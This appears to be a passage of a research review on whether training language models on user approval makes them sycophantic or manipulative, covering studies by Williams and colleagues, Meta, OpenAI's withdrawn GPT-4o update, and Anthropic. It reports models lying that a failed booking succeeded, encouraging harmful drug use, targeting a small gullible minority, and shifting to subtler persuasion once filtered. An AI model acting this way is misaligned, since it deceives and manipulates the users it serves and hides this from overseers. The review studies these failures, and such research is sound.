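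Repeated interaction with an AI system during an experiment can shift people's judgements somewhat. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI system's answer each time. They changed their own answer in about a third of the cases where the system disagreed with them, and the interaction increased their bias. But these were judgements of fact, not preferences such as how much scandal someone wants to read.

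The news assistant shows why the length of an experiment matters so much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers begin with an average ideal share of 0.2 and adapt gradually to a feed with a share of θ. One group is heading for an ideal of 0.2 + 0.5θ and covers 2 per cent of the remaining distance each week. Another is heading for 0.2 + 1.5θ, up to a maximum of 1, but covers only 0.64 per cent a week. For small values of θ, the rise in the average ideal per unit of θ is as follows:

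| Length of experiment | Readers who adapt faster | Readers who adapt more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 1 year | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 3 years | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Full adaptation | 0.50 | 1.50 |

After seven weeks the two groups look the same. But with squared loss, the theorem guarantees convergence only for a response below 1, and the faster group's final response is below that limit while the slower group's is above it. If the company started with an empty feed and waited for full adaptation before each retraining, the faster group's feed would settle at 0.4. The slower group's feed would go to 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 and then 1. Even in a three-year experiment, the slower group's measured response would be just below the limit.

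### A study that could estimate the long-run response

To estimate a long-run distribution map for values, researchers would have to keep different people at different levels of exposure for years. For example, a news service could randomly assign consenting new readers to one of five shares of sensational items, from 0.1 to 0.9. Each reader's share should stay fixed, because retraining would let her changing taste alter it. Using five levels could reveal a bend or jump that a comparison of two would miss.

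After a year or two, some readers would switch to another level. If their tastes gradually came to match those of readers who had always been at that level, researchers could model tastes well as a function of the current feed. If a difference remained, they would also have to model past exposure, as the results from X suggest.

Readers also influence one another, so an experiment that changes one person's feed while her friends keep theirs can miss changes that spread through conversation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that showing that a company has a lot of power requires applying its action to everyone at once. Some parts of the study should therefore assign whole towns or groups of friends to the same level.

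The researchers would have to measure values outside the feed. Every few months, they could ask readers to choose a week's news from the full range of stories, and to say how much entertainment they would give up to be better informed. They could randomly vary the wording of these questions to check how much it affected the answers. At the start, each reader would also record which changes in her taste she would welcome, and later she would say whether she was glad of how it had changed. At the end, everyone would get the same feed for several months so the researchers could see which differences lasted.

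Such a study would need to be large. By the standard formula, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations between two groups requires about 1,100 people in each. A difference of 0.05 standard deviations requires about 6,300 in each, or more than 31,000 readers for five groups. Assigning whole towns to groups would raise the number further.

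People who dislike a feed full of scandal would tend to leave, so those who stayed would have always liked it or got used to it. The researchers would therefore have to keep surveying those who left. They also could not ethically keep someone for years on a feed that seemed to be harming her, so the study might never measure the strongest responses.

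## Whether training on user feedback produces manipulation

The planning view predicts that a system rewarded by the people it affects will learn to influence them. Researchers can sometimes test this without waiting years, by training a model on people's reactions and looking at what it learns.

Three claims are easy to confuse: that models may please users by telling them what they like to hear, that models may change what users believe or want, and that models may do so because training rewarded the change. Only changes that training rewarded can count as manipulation. A chatbot that tells a contented smoker to carry on pleases him without changing him. If it makes another smoker drop his plan to quit, it has changed him, but this could be a side effect of a cheerful tone that earns good ratings from everyone.

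### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the prediction on language models. They started with a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, played by another language model, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the ones users approved of and fewer like the others, and repeated the process with the new version. They used four settings:

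| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes support for it | To encourage the user, even with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim that it had booked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
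| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in models from another family, including one more than three times as large.

These settings test more than one claim. In the therapy and politics settings, users already have a wish or an opinion, and the model learns to please them. In the booking setting, the lie earns approval because the user believes it, so the reward depends on changing a belief. The advice setting comes closest to the planning view. Users who take the harmful step have a good experience and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly as a result, so changing their decision raises the model's reward. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

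The conversations lasted only one or two replies, so influence of this kind doesn't require a long horizon. The advice gets a good rating one reply later, but the lie about the booking gets one immediately, so a developer who trained the model only on immediate ratings would still reward the lie. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was too unstable to show whether longer horizons increase it.

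### Two users in a hundred

Many real users would reward a chatbot for good advice about drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users approved of sound advice, but some "gameable" users approved of encouragement. The gameable users' background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and behave properly with the rest. The result also held when the notes did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

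A model can do this if it can tell gameable users from other users. For illustration, suppose gameable users approve of 90 per cent of encouraging replies and 30 per cent of honest ones, while other users approve of 10 per cent of encouraging replies and 70 per cent of honest ones.

| Policy | Replies that get a thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 11.6% |
| Be honest with everyone | 69.2% |
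| Encourage only the gameable 2 per cent | 70.4% |

The targeted policy's average approval is only 1.2 points higher than the honest policy's, so a company that watched this average would see a slight improvement. Performative power can also hide large effects on a few users, because it too is an average over everyone. If a model moves 2 per cent of its users by a full unit and does not move the rest, the average movement is 0.02.

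### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. It improved the model's scores on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), so a developer who relied on those tests might think the problem solved. In the therapy experiment with 2 per cent gameable users, the trained model's scores on these tests did not differ from the original model's, even without the safety examples.

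They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying and learned to discourage the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The user would soon have discovered the lie, but pressure on what she wants is harder for her or a filter to detect.

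When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence about whether the model was planning to manipulate anyone.

### What simulated users leave out

The researchers decided what their simulated users would approve of, so the experiments cannot show how common such users are among real people. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough for training to produce manipulation, but the size of that minority still determines how many people a company would harm.

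A model can also learn tricks that work only on a simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that exploit a simulated user's predictable phrasing, for instance by prompting it for extra hints, which raises their training reward without a matching improvement at the task. The reward rose faster and higher when the simulator's replies varied little. Researchers can check for this problem by testing the trained agent on users played by a different model. A human reader can recognise the flattery and lies in Williams and colleagues' experiments, so they are probably not just quirks of one simulator, but this doesn't show how well they would work on people.

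The simulation also starts each conversation with a new user from a fixed population, so users in the tenth round have the same weaknesses as those in the first. Real users might become more dependent on a flattering chatbot, or they might notice the flattery and stop rewarding it. The simulation allows neither, so it can show a model learning to exploit people's weaknesses but not a lasting change in what people value.

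Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. The reward depended on what the evaluators came to believe. The study supports the claim that models learn to change people when the change is rewarded, but the changes were in beliefs about whether an answer is right, which are easier to change and to check than values.

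### Real users' reactions as a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on the reactions of people who used Meta's AI chatbot. Users can mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict these hearts, then rewarded a chatbot based on the predictions and on scores for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts and randomly assigned users to them. Each version received at least a million prompts.

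| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The two versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. People often give a heart as they leave, so the version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent.

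Only the weight on hearts differed, so this is strong evidence that rewarding approval makes a model try to please users. But Han and colleagues measured users' clicks and did not check whether their beliefs or wants had changed, and an unnecessary goodbye presumably changes neither.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar problem. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learned to favour flattery. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped treating the model's predictions as a direct reward and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

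### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

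OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

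Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those used for release decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI released it largely because of their reactions. The user trial could hardly have caught the sycophancy, because it measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

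The episode supports the claim that approval-based training makes models please people. It is weaker evidence about the cause than Meta's experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison without the thumbs-based reward. OpenAI also reported no measurements of whether users' beliefs or values changed during those few days.

### Agreement that comes from elsewhere

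If training on approval were the main source of sycophancy, models should agree with users much less before that training begins. Huang and Cai (2026) looked for this pattern in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 741 saved versions of 30 openly available model lineages, from early training on text to the released chatbots. They gave each version a short moral story and a verdict attributed to the assistant, followed by either disagreement or a neutral remark from the user. They then measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

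In most lineages, models already gave way to disagreement before post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In one lineage, the increase caused by disagreement rose from 24 to 59 percentage points when the developers introduced data containing instructions, still before post-training. Across the lineages, this increase typically changed by 11 points, up or down, between the end of that early training and the released model.

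Post-training had a clearer effect on which questions a model gave way on, since models built on the same base but trained differently gave way on different questions. Post-training can therefore make a model give way more on particular questions without making it do so more on average, which is consistent with the targeted behaviour in the therapy experiment. But giving way to an objection is only one form of sycophancy, and Huang and Cai did not isolate the effect of training on users' ratings.

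A model can also learn to agree with users as a side effect of training for a different goal. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tuning models for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 when the user stated a belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most evidence linking human feedback to sycophancy is observational. It is often unclear whether the cause is the learned reward, the method that optimises it, or both.

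Sycophancy is also hard to measure. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test in which a language model rewrote people's comments on personal disputes to sound more open to the other person's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, yet the rewritten comments scored much higher for sycophancy. A test can therefore count courtesy as flattery. It can also miss flattery that occurs with only a few users, so a developer's single sycophancy score could be too high or too low.

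### Whether flattery changes people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured the effects of sycophancy on users. They first collected 2,000 Reddit posts in which forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The 11 chatbots they tested told the poster they were not at fault in an average of 51 per cent of cases.

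Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of an AI model. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a scale from 1 to 7, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they also rated the replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Another 804 people read a reply to an invented dispute, and the effects on their judgement were larger. The version published in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), includes a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

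Random assignment makes this good evidence that sycophancy changes people's judgements, at least for a short time. However, everyone in the live experiment talked to either the sycophantic or the non-sycophantic version, so part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic version making people doubt themselves. Someone may also feel surer that she was right about a quarrel without changing her values, including her view of when people ought to apologise.

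The experiment does not show whether people gave higher ratings because their judgement had changed. They may enjoy agreement whether or not it convinces them. In that case, training on their ratings would still produce a model that makes people less willing to apologise, but as a side effect.

### Signs of influence in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Language models read and classified the conversations to protect users' privacy. The researchers looked for three kinds of disempowerment, in which a user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values.

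A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as a reply that confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

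Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations. Signs that a user had acted against her own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it, appeared in 0.018 per cent. Dividing these shares by the figure for severe potential wouldn't show how often that potential becomes real, because the shares also include moderate cases.

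The researchers detected no case in which a user's value judgement had actually been distorted, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised the distortion and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed would usually see nothing to complain about, so the method is least able to detect the kind of change that matters most for value sets.

Most of the distorted beliefs seemed to start with the users, who brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, asked Claude to confirm it, and built on the confirmation they got. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how far these beliefs would have developed without Claude. The classifiers also made mistakes, although more than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

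Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief also got a higher share, but those in which users showed signs of regretting their actions got a lower one. Users therefore seem to mark down harmful conversations mainly when they notice the harm. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

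Using these ratings directly as a reward could reward a model for disempowering people. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a developer's actual reward has this effect. They used a preference model designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, of the kind that scores replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. This counts against the idea that any training on human preferences pushes models towards disempowering people, although the preference model didn't discourage such replies either. It also fits OpenAI's account, in which another reward signal had restrained sycophancy until the update weakened that signal.

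### Designs that could separate the three claims

| Claim | What researchers have to vary | What they have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Models please users | The weight on user approval in training | The model's replies and users' ratings |
| Models change users | Which model people talk to | Beliefs and values outside the conversation, before and after |
| Models change users because that was rewarded | Whether a change in the user can affect the reward | How much the resulting models change people |

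Han and colleagues have carried out the first design, and Cheng and colleagues have carried out much of the second for judgements about one quarrel. Combining the two designs would be a large improvement. A company could train several versions with different weights on approval, randomly assign consenting users to them for months, and survey their values separately. If their values changed more with the versions that gave approval more weight, training on approval would be the cause, though the change could still be a side effect.

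In a simulation, researchers can remove the reward for changing a user. In the advice setting, they could make the simulated user equally likely to smoke whatever the model said, with everything else unchanged. If the model still learned to omit the drawbacks, it would be doing so for some other reason, such as users' liking for an encouraging tone. If it no longer learned to omit them, it had originally done so because influencing the user's decision increased its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their definition of user tampering on a similar comparison.

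Testing this is harder with real people, because nobody can switch off a reply's effect on its reader. One approximation is to have some users read the other person's account of a quarrel before they rate the chatbot's advice. A model trained on those ratings would receive less reward for a one-sided picture that users stop believing once they hear the other side. But the account might also make users dislike flattery that had never convinced them, so a difference between this model and one trained on the other users' ratings would still have more than one possible explanation.

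The distinction affects which remedies are likely to work. If a model changes people only because it has learned a cheerful, agreeable tone, correcting the tone may be enough. If changing people is itself what earns the reward, training still rewards other methods after one is blocked, as happened when the filtered booking assistant stopped lying and began to question the trip.
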